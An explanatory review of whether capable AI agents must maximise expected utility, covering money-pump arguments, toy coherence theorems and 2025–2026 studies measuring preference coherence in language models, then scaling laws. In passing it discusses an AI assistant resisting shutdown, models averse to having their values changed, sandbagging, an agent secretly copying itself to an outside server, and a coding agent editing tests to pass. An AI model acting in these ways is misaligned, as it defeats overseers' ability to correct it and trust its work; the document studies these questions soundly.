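Even if every departure from the axioms were exploitable, capable agents might not remove them all. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales accepts that developers and market competition will push AI systems towards competence, and that competence may make them less exploitable. But he doubts that this pressure will make them fully immune.

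Company boards face strong competitive pressure too, and many decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans, from best to worst, Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. In theory someone could drain its money by repeatedly charging it to switch to a plan it prefers, but companies whose boards vote this way do well enough.

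Bales thinks immunity to money pumps is less beneficial than it looks. To run a money pump, someone must know the agent's preferences and have the right things to trade. Most swindlers use lies, threats or better information, and these work just as well on an agent that obeys every axiom of expected utility theory.

Immunity also has drawbacks. Maximising expected utility exactly takes an impractical amount of computation if the agent has a detailed picture of the world. Training effort used to make the agent consistent could have made it better at something else. And an AI with circular preferences may not want a coherent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and designs a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to swap C for A, even though the first AI prefers C.

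Wentworth and Lorell would object that coherence has little to do with swindlers. Omohundro's taxi passenger wastes money even though nobody is trying to exploit her. This weakens Bales's point about benefits, but not his point about drawbacks. Bales thinks a more modest claim may still be true: the pressure will push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet. That would be a tendency rather than a bound, and nobody has worked out how close the systems would get.

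### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different problem. He pointed out that even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion doesn't rule out any behaviour. For any policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to the action the policy takes after each possible history of events, and 0 to every other action. The policy maximises this function.

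A robot that only twitches is therefore an expected-utility maximiser. The agent that paid 3 to get A back is one too, if it values holding A, C, B and A in that order. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares the agent's trades with a trip to Paris. A traveller who pays to fly there and back hasn't fallen for a money pump, because she wanted the trip.

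Thornley thinks that some sensible agents don't maximise expected utility, and Shah thinks that every agent does. Both can be right, because they mean utility functions over different things. Shah means utility functions over whole histories, and one of these can be found to fit any behaviour. Thornley's agent has no utility function over eggs and albums that fits its choices. Anyone making the coherence argument has to specify what the utility function is over, and choose a kind that some agents lack.

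Shah thinks people probably will build AI systems that pursue goals, but for reasons unrelated to these theorems. He therefore doesn't conclude that AI is safe.

One proposal for ruling out the twitching robot comes from Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, which suggests that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as a maximiser. A chess program meets this test. The robot fails it because a program that prints "twitch" over and over is much shorter than one that models the world and the robot's peculiar utility function.

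This definition is appealing and suits the search for macroscopic laws, which are also short descriptions that predict. Shah replied that meeting the definition isn't enough to show that an agent is dangerous. Many people can best predict what their laptop will do by imagining that it wants something, but this doesn't mean they should worry that it will take over the world. Another difficulty is that finding the shortest description of an agent's behaviour requires already knowing a good deal about that behaviour.

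### Pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks Shah's objection proves less than people suppose. Coherence can be useful for prediction if it makes some behaviour more likely, even if it makes none impossible.

She also distinguishes an agent's behaviour from its internal preferences. In her example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for limiting access to the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. Some strange utility function would justify these choices, but if the assistant actually just wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change.

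Grace describes three ways such pressure could act. An agent might correct its own preferences, its makers might correct them, or it might lose out to more coherent competitors. She expects the agent to end up as a less wasteful version of itself. For example, if it used to value a red ball at anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls, it will probably settle on about 12. It is unlikely to develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of trades. Because waste makes any goal harder to achieve, she thinks more coherent agents will usually look more goal-directed.

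This seems plausible for agents that already have something like preferences, but Grace says it isn't always clear what inside a system would count as one. She also doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Humans still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), also by Grace, says an agent will correct itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to care, treats the loss as a reason to become coherent, and can change its own preferences, so the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

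### A theorem that does rule something out

Wentworth and Lorell answer Shah by restricting what the utility function can depend on. In *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), an agent moves between states in a world without chance, and only the state at some final time T has value.

Suppose an agent in one of three rooms, red, blue or green, can move to any other at each step, but its policy is always to stay where it is. If this policy is optimal, red must be at least as good as the other two, because an agent that starts in red could have left. The same goes for blue and green, so all three rooms must be equally good. The policy therefore can't be optimal for any agent that prefers one room to another.

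The general proof works backwards from the end:

1. Suppose that from one state the policy moves to A when it could have moved to B, and from another state, at the same time step, it moves to B when it could have moved to A.
2. If the policy is optimal, A and B must be equally valuable at that time.
3. The value of A is the value of the final state that the policy reaches from A, and likewise for B. So those two final states must be equally valuable.
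4. If equalities like this link all the final states, the agent can't care about any of them more than another.

Conversely, if the equalities don't link all the final states, the policy is optimal for some set of unequal values. The theorem doesn't require anyone to offer the agent trades, and a version of it covers agents that are approximately optimal.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their theorem depends heavily on the restriction, because every policy would again be optimal for some set of rewards if earlier steps could carry them. The theorem also leaves out uncertainty, and its proof fails if the agent can't see the full state of the world. The agent that stays in its room behaves just like the one that never trades its pizza. The theorem shows that such an agent isn't steering towards a preferred final state, which is compatible with Thornley's view that it has gaps in its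 preferences.

A commenter on *A simple toy coherence theorem* asked why we should expect a superintelligent AI to come from this restricted class of agents. The usual answer is that training will produce such an agent, because reinforcement learning that grades results will penalise running in circles, even if some utility function favours it. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on training and doesn't show that competence alone would put an agent in this class.

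Developers could also train agents that do not simply maximise profit. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* describes a trading agent that copies a profit-maximiser whenever the profit-maximiser would do something legal, and otherwise makes no trade. This agent has a valid utility function, defined partly over its own actions. A crude way to build it would be to train the profit-maximiser and then train a second agent to imitate its legal trades, which might roughly double the cost. The essay acknowledges that this method would fail if the first agent were superintelligent and dangerous before anyone could copy it. It concludes that people should argue directly about which agents are easier to train and more competitive.

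### Has utility theory predicted anything?

In late 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed this question online with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Ngo asked which successful predictions people had made with expected utility theory. He thought a theory deep enough to describe all intelligent agents should have produced some surprising ones.

Yudkowsky replied that the theory's predictions rarely look new because people already expect them from common sense. Evolutionary psychology has the same problem, since its prediction that people will enjoy sex impresses nobody. He regarded the Apollo programme as strong evidence for the theory, because humans went to the Moon even though evolution had shaped them to run around the savanna. He also predicted that if regulation stops people from making money in one way, they will look for another.

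When pressed for an advance prediction, he said that a large network trained until it solves many new problems will tend to give weights to outcomes and to the possible paths towards them. He predicted that, by default, it will then roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources between competing plans. Researchers can test this, and some have begun to measure it in language models.

Ngo wasn't satisfied, because people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they already know. He and Yudkowsky continued the argument in remarks quoted at the start of a later discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky suggested that utility theory is more like probability theory or calculus, which aren't expected to predict the motion of planets by themselves, than like Newton's theory of gravity. He thought the proper question was how we know that a real system comes close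 to the abstraction. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense, and that he wanted new predictions to tell precise concepts from evocative metaphors.

Yudkowsky is right that we don't test mathematics by experiment, but this makes Ngo's request more reasonable. The theorem about preferences is secure, but predicting anything from it requires the empirical claim that advanced AI will resemble the agents the theorem describes.

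Yudkowsky told Ngo that he was less confident in his own argument than in the impossibility of perpetual motion machines. If they were debating thermodynamics, he said, he would simply say that nobody can build such a machine, and the debate would be over. Here he was reasoning from two main examples of general optimisation, natural selection and humans, and he had seen the results of both before he explained them.

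### From coherence to an action

Suppose all we know about an AI office assistant is that it is coherent, and its manager plans to switch it off before it has finished a report. We can't predict whether it will resist, because resisting and complying each maximise some utility function.

Now suppose the assistant cares only about whether the report is finished by morning, and values a finished report at 1 and an unfinished one at 0. Its choice then depends on its beliefs. It thinks there is a 90% chance that a colleague will finish the report if it shuts down. It resists if it thinks resisting would raise the chance of the report being finished to 95%, but shuts down if it thinks resisting would cause a dispute and lower the chance to 80%.

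Finally, suppose that disobeying its manager also lowers the assistant's utility by 0.1. Resisting is then worth at most 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, which is less than 0.9, so it shuts down in both cases. All these versions of the assistant are coherent. To predict what it will do, we need to know what it values, how much it values each thing, what it believes and what it can do. Bales suggests that once we know enough about an AI's goals to use the expected-utility model, we may learn more from that knowledge than from the model.

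## Measurements of coherence in language models

Yudkowsky predicted that a large network trained on many new problems will come to weigh outcomes against each other. Researchers can test this by asking a language model to make many choices, checking how well a single utility function fits its answers, and repeating the test on more capable models. If models become more coherent as they become more capable, the fit should improve.

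"Coherence" has several meanings in this research. A model makes consistent choices if a single ranking of outcomes fits its answers. It makes consistent errors if it makes the same mistakes each time it repeats a task. It has a persistent goal if it works towards the same result in many situations and finds another way when the usual one is blocked. None of these guarantees the others. Someone can rank ten charities consistently in a survey without ever giving to any of them. A calculator that always rounds down makes consistent errors but has no goals. Beginners at chess try to win every game, even though their mistakes differ from one game to the next.

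### Forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the choices of 23 language models, 18 open and 5 proprietary. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot, or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. In each question, they showed the model two descriptions and asked it to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which it would prefer. They asked each question with the descriptions in both orders and pooled the answers.

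They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because models don't always answer the same way, each utility has an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For example, if the two averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome 84% of the time.

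As models got larger, the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately and circular preferences became rarer. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its outcomes. When asked about chains of events, they tended to value an intermediate state according to how likely it was to lead to a good ending. This pattern disappeared when the stated probabilities were unrealistic. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

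These results are the best evidence that coherence grows with capability, and they partly answer Ngo's request for a prediction that could have failed. But the models only answered questions about what they would prefer. Forced choices also hide gaps in preferences. Mazeika and colleagues treat larger models' more decisive choices as a sign of completeness, but someone with such a gap between Thornley's egg and album could also learn to answer decisively when forced to choose.

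Some of the fitted preferences are relevant to instrumental convergence. Regardless of capability, models moderately favoured outcomes that gave an AI power without coercion, but more capable models were more averse to coercive power. They were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. That resembles goal preservation, though Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models resist changes to their values.

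### Changing the question slightly

A utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, so a harder test is whether the same values carry over to new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from worst to best. Versions of an outcome about press freedom, for instance, might range from a country that jails its journalists to one that protects them by law. A model that prefers the middle version to some unrelated outcome should also prefer the better versions to that outcome.

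Ajayi and colleagues used 100 ladders, each a series of seven outcomes ordered from worst to best. Each model chose between every outcome on a ladder and 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's outcome over one unrelated outcome as the ladder's outcome improved. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves never went down.

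When models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so the failures don't seem to come from confusion about which rung was better. The failures appeared when models also compared the rungs with an unrelated outcome. A model's preferences could then be circular, with the better rung preferred to the worse one, the worse one to the unrelated outcome, and the unrelated outcome to the better rung.

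Nor did the pass rate rise steadily with size in the GPT-5.4 family, the one Ajayi and colleagues examined most closely:

| Model | Curves that passed, reasoning off | Curves that passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting the models reason before answering helped at every size, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Reasoning doesn't help every model family, though. The pass rate of GLM-4.5, an open Chinese model, fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning on.

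The test is also an odd measure of coherence because it fails a curve for one small dip, even if the rest rises steeply, but passes a curve that is flat. A model that always picked the ladder's outcome, however bad the version, would therefore get a perfect score. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, passed 80.1% of the time, but its curves were notably flat, and only 58% of its comparisons showed a statistically reliable upward trend, against an average of 77.2% for all models. Most curves did rise overall, so the models' answers are far from random.

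Ajayi and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the claim that coherence emerges with scale. That is fair, but results from three sizes of one model family can't refute a trend across 23 models, especially as developers often train small models to imitate larger ones. The two studies also measure different things. A model can have very few circles among 500 fixed outcomes and still make many small reversals among closely related ones.

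### Position and irrelevant options

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investments. Each investment had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

The models did very well on some of the tests. Every model always favoured an investment with a higher return and less risk over one that was worse in both respects. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to a perfect 1.000 for four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. All 12 models were averse to risk, but to different degrees.

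The models did much worse when Buchanan and Foster changed something that shouldn't matter. In one test, options A and B were the same investment, so a model with no bias toward either letter should pick each half the time. The score was 1 for an even split and 0 for a model that always picked the same letter. GPT-4o scored 0.009 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.000. Buchanan and Foster point out that the bias costs the investor nothing in this test, but it can determine which investment a model picks when two different investments are almost equally attractive.

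Another test added a third investment that was clearly worse than the other two. This shouldn't affect the odds of choosing one of the original pair over the other. A score of 1 means the odds stayed the same, and a score of 0.5 means they changed threefold. The models scored between 0.122 and 0.920.

Larger models did worse on this test in each family with two sizes of the same generation. The score fell from 0.920 to 0.763 in Llama 3.1, from 0.644 to 0.322 in Qwen 3, and from 0.586 to 0.301 between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Part of the drop may come from the test itself, because a model that barely distinguishes between investments has little room to be inconsistent, while one with strong preferences can show large changes in odds. Buchanan and Foster find that adding the third option mostly changes how strongly a model prefers one investment, not which one it prefers. Whether larger models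 look more coherent therefore depends on whether a study measures the order of their preferences or the strength.

Pooling answers can hide the effect of position. If a model always chooses the first option, pooling both orders gives 50% for each outcome, which looks like indifference even though the model was decisive every time. Buchanan and Foster also average over both orders before testing transitivity, so their high scores describe the model's choices after this correction.

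Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, examined what happens without pooling. They showed five models pairs of short stories about moral violations, such as cruelty, disloyalty or unfairness, and asked which was worse. They used six sets of stories of differing severity and presented each set in two orders, which made 60 sets of choices across the five models.

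In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the seven moral principles predicted the more likely answer to every question. Random answers would fit some ranking in only about one set in 400. But only 8 sets still fitted when the model had to agree with the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair of principles.

Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to fit one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok's ranking was almost reversed, which a strong bias towards one position could cause.

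When Wasson and colleagues averaged across all the sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For three of these models, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. A utility function fitted to pooled answers may therefore describe an average that doesn't match the model's choices in any single conversation. This doesn't show that Mazeika and colleagues' results are an artefact, because Wasson and colleagues averaged over different stories as well as different orders.

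Wasson and colleagues also tested models without reasoning, which matters because reasoning seems to make models more coherent. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on the four axioms behind expected utility. Models that could reason before answering satisfied the axioms more consistently than those that couldn't, which often broke basic requirements. In a separate set of gambles, the small model Qwen3-4B with reasoning nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value. For example, it would take a 10% chance of $100, worth $10 on average, over a certain $5.

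This could be a preference, or the model may be treating the question as an arithmetic problem. When one extra sentence in the prompt told it to act afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. An observer who had measured its attitude to risk without that sentence would have predicted this behaviour badly.

### Perfect scores

Even if a model passed every such test, we wouldn't know its goals. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains that obeying the axioms guarantees only that some utility function fits the model's choices. That function could rank curing diseases above spreading them, or the reverse, and many functions may fit a finite number of choices.

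Andrews sees this as an advantage for some purposes. Developers can check a model's consistency, or train it to be more consistent, without deciding what it should value or using human labels. They would still need other methods to make its values good.

Andrews also explains why a high score may mean little. In a 2023 study, GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods, and its choices scored above 0.997 on a standard index of consistency, where 1 is perfect. Human subjects in comparable experiments scored lower. GPT-3.5 was a weak model by today's standards, so either such consistency takes little capability or the test was too easy. He notes that tests with more goods and more budgets would be harder to pass.

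### Offering models what they prefer

A utility function fitted to a model's answers would be much more useful if it also predicted what the model does when it isn't asked about its preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether such functions do this for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5.

They first repeated the forced-choice method with four kinds of outcome: saving the lives of people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals of various species, and adopting various policies. They fitted a separate utility function for each model and each kind of outcome, 28 in all. The models were highly coherent by this standard, since the functions predicted choices not used in the fitting with an average accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

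The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese to English. Each prompt presented the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing what the prompts had promised.

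The models did not write measurably better texts to get outcomes they ranked highly, although they should have if they wanted those outcomes. Across 8,400 comparisons, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect.

Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

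| First prompt compared with second | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort, no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The effort instruction had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the first row can't be explained by judges failing to recognise better work or models being unable to produce it. Reports on technical failures were also about 66 words longer with the instruction, but less than 2 words longer when the model was writing for a preferred outcome.

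Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the stakes were too low. Larger differences in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality, and promising to save 1,000 lives didn't improve quality compared with promising nothing. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either.

The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, and someone who thinks a prize is fictional has no reason to work harder for it. But that wouldn't explain the last row of the table, because a fictional harm shouldn't make anyone write worse. Perhaps the models reacted to harmful words in the prompt rather than to the consequences of winning. Zhou and Ackerman chose these harmful outcomes because training had probably taught models to avoid them, and they excluded outright refusals.

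The results for harmful outcomes also limit Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion. An aversion to causing harm did seem to affect the models' work, even if their fitted preferences among countries, animals and policies did not. The experiment does show that a utility function can predict 94% of a model's choices and still fail to predict how hard the model works. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the latest frontier models, and they acknowledge that preferences might affect behaviour in other settings.

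### Preferences that do predict behaviour

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured which entities five frontier models said they preferred, then tested whether these preferences predicted the models' donation advice, refusals and task performance. In earlier experiments, researchers had usually told models to act in a particular way, which makes it hard to tell whether the models were acting on their preferences or following instructions.

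Zhou and Ackerman report that the models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, with mixed or no effects on task performance. The two studies therefore agree more than a reader would expect from their titles. Recommending a charity is a choice between options, much like answering the questions used to measure preferences. Doing a task badly because it benefits a disliked organisation is quite different, and neither study found that measured preferences reliably had this effect.

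Slama and colleagues were interested in sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, but they didn't measure it directly. A model can sandbag to serve its own preferences only if those preferences affect its performance, so the mixed results on performance are mildly reassuring.

Games give another way to compare preferences with behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to direct questions to predict their choices in the final round of several games. The final round has no later moves to plan for, so poor planning can't explain a wrong prediction. The predictions were still inaccurate, most consistently about how much money the model itself would earn.

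Utility functions thus seem to be a fitted regularity with a narrow range. They predict a model's new choices when these resemble the ones they were fitted to, and sometimes predict its advice, but they can't yet replace direct observation of what the model does on a job.

### Errors that change from run to run

Other researchers start from a model's mistakes. If an advanced AI system fails, will it consistently pursue the wrong goal, or will it do something different and senseless each time? Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by running the same model on the same task at least 30 times. They divided its error into two parts:

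error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from their average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model gives the same answers every time, and 1 if its answers vary but their average is correct.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family on several kinds of task:

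- multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge
- repairs to real software, marked by automatic tests
- questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected

The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, which could explain the rise. So Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question that had more reasoning than usual with runs that had less. The longer runs were about as accurate on average but had considerably higher error-incoherence.

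When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so thinking for longer doesn't necessarily make a model erratic. Perhaps a model reasons for longer when it has already gone wrong. In that case, unusually long reasoning would be a useful warning sign, but shortening it wouldn't help.

In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate on both sets of questions.

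Hägele and colleagues also built a toy model of a goal-seeking AI. They trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks got closer to that point, but bias shrank faster than variance as network size increased. In this model, greater size improved the networks' ability to learn the right target faster than it improved their ability to move towards it reliably.

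Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers. Averaging is a sensible remedy for exam questions, but an agent can't apply it to an action it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a database.

Hägele and colleagues therefore predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This would be an important macroscopic law about failures, but the prediction depends on whether error-incoherence measures what its name suggests.

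### What the measure counts

A small example shows the difficulty. A question has four options, A to D, and A is correct. Each answer can be written as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. Squared bias is the squared distance between the average list and the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance between each answer's list and the average list. These definitions are based on the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. Hägele and colleagues use a logarithmic version for their main results but report similar patterns with both.

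If a model is right 90% of the time and otherwise answers B, its average list is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Squared bias is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The correct answers are also at a squared distance of 0.02 from the average, while the wrong ones are at 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. So the variance is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18, and error-incoherence is 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.9. The same calculation for other patterns gives:

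| The model's answers | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Half A, half B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| B, C and D equally often, never A | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

In the first three rows, every error is the same, but the score rises from 0 to 0.9 because the model makes this error less often. If a model gives only one distinct wrong answer to a question, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy. The model in the last row picks its wrong answers at random, yet it scores lower than the model that is usually right and makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong.

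A model's errors can be purposeful even when its error-incoherence is high. For example, an agent might do honest work in nine runs out of ten and copy itself to an outside server in the tenth. If we mark each run as honest or not, the agent's error-incoherence is 0.9, so it would count as a hot mess, even though it might be choosing carefully when to copy itself.

This problem is even clearer in the software tasks, where Hägele and colleagues recorded only whether the model's code passed each automatic test. For a test that the code passes with probability p, squared bias is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is again p. This measure does not indicate whether the failures had anything in common.

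This weakens the results on model size most. If larger models get a hard question right more often but keep making the same mistake when they fail, error-incoherence rises simply because of how it is calculated. On easy questions, a good model's few errors may be on questions it always gets wrong, for instance because the answer key is wrong. That would lower error-incoherence without making the model more coherent.

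The comparison of long and short runs on the same question is more reliable, because average accuracy was similar in both groups. The higher score for long runs means either that their wrong answers varied more or that more of their errors were on questions the model sometimes gets right. Either finding would help someone decide whether to run a task again.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is relative, and that a model can make fewer errors while its error-incoherence rises. They studied tasks with clear correct answers because bias has no meaning without a target, and they leave the search for hidden goals to other work. These caveats are reasonable, but they don't justify inferring from varied outcomes that a model has no stable wrong goal.

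Hägele and colleagues would expect the opposite result if developers trained a model on the wrong objective, because greater capability may remove other sources of error and leave the error caused by that objective. For example, developers who reward a coding agent for passing tests might get an agent that edits the tests, and a more capable agent might do so every time. The researchers believe their own tasks involved little of this problem. Their prediction of accidents is therefore weakest where developers have rewarded the wrong thing, and they recommend more research on such cases.

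### Testing for a persistent goal

An agent with a persistent goal can behave very inconsistently, just as someone driving to the airport turns left at some junctions and right at others. For most of their tasks, Hägele and colleagues compare final answers rather than the steps that led to them, so they don't mistake this kind of inconsistency for incoherence.

For the open-ended safety questions, the researchers instead converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much these lists varied. Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently almost every time. A model with no settled view could do this, but so could a model that firmly opposed being disconnected and gave a different argument each time. Telling these apart requires checking whether the answers all support the same outcome.

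The better test is to obstruct the agent. An agent that is only repeating a habit will carry on as before or stop, while one with a goal will look for another route. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did this by blocking the official procedure in their office tasks, but the goal came from the task. To find goals that don't come from the task, researchers would have to vary both the task and the obstacle and see whether the model keeps working towards a result that nobody asked for. Running that test on increasingly capable models would show whether persistent goals become more common, which fitted utilities and error-incoherence cannot show.

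## Scaling laws for loss and capability

Researchers have to measure capability to find out whether coherence rises with it, and they also have to forecast capability to make predictions from the result. The best-tested tools for this are scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size or to the amount of data or computation used to train it.

Scaling laws predict loss better than they predict any other measure of performance. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model processes a huge amount of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if p is 0.5, and 4.6 if p is 0.01. Researchers average the model's loss over text it wasn't trained on. A model with an average loss of 2 is about as uncertain as if it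 were choosing between e^2, or roughly seven, equally likely tokens. This number of equally likely tokens is the model's perplexity.

### The formula and its constants

The most widely used scaling law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can always guess the next word. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data.

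In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude. They advised developers with more computation to use most of it for larger models. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaplan's recommendation left early language models with too little training data. Researchers later traced the two teams' disagreement to details such as how to count parameters, which matter most in small models.

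Hoffmann's constants were wrong too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of Hoffmann's charts and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. The reported margins of error were also too narrow. Margins that small would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team had probably done fewer than 500.

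| Constant | Original | Corrected (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

Hoffmann's team built a model called Chinchilla to test their conclusion. It had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so the corrected formula predicts a loss of

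1.817 + 482.01/(7 × 10^10)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.3658 = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.97.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher took a similar amount of computation to train, but it had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 = 2.00, so Chinchilla should be the better model despite being a quarter of the size. Chinchilla does score higher, 111 to 104, on an index of many benchmarks in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, though the margins of error overlap widely.

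Training a model ten times Chinchilla's size on ten times the data would take 100 times the computation and, under the corrected constants, lower the predicted loss to 1.89. The original constants give 1.81 for the same run, which is just below the corrected value of E, the loss that no amount of computation could get below. The two fits differ by less than 3% for Chinchilla, so formulas that give similar losses for present models can still imply different limits. E is uncertain by about 0.03. Whether much larger runs are possible depends on chips, power and data.

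The law also describes only well-tuned models. Before training, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters using many combinations of settings. When they tried four combinations at each size, no law was visible. The law appeared with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. Tuning matters less for large models, because a greater share of the possible settings works nearly as well as the best.

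The formula itself is also not settled. *Skaling* (2026) tests a version in which model size and data interact instead of contributing separate terms. On one full dataset, this version cut the error of predictions for larger models by about two thirds.

### Why loss might follow a power law

The usual explanation starts with a power law in the training text. Suppose the text contains many facts, and the kth most common one appears with frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a). A model with room for n facts learns the n most common ones. Its remaining loss comes from the rarer facts, whose frequencies add up to roughly a constant times 1/n^a. The loss therefore follows a power law in model size, with an exponent that depends on the text.

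Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents come from how the networks work and would be much the same for most kinds of text. Their formula adds three sources of error to the unavoidable loss L₀:

L = L₀ + c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ.

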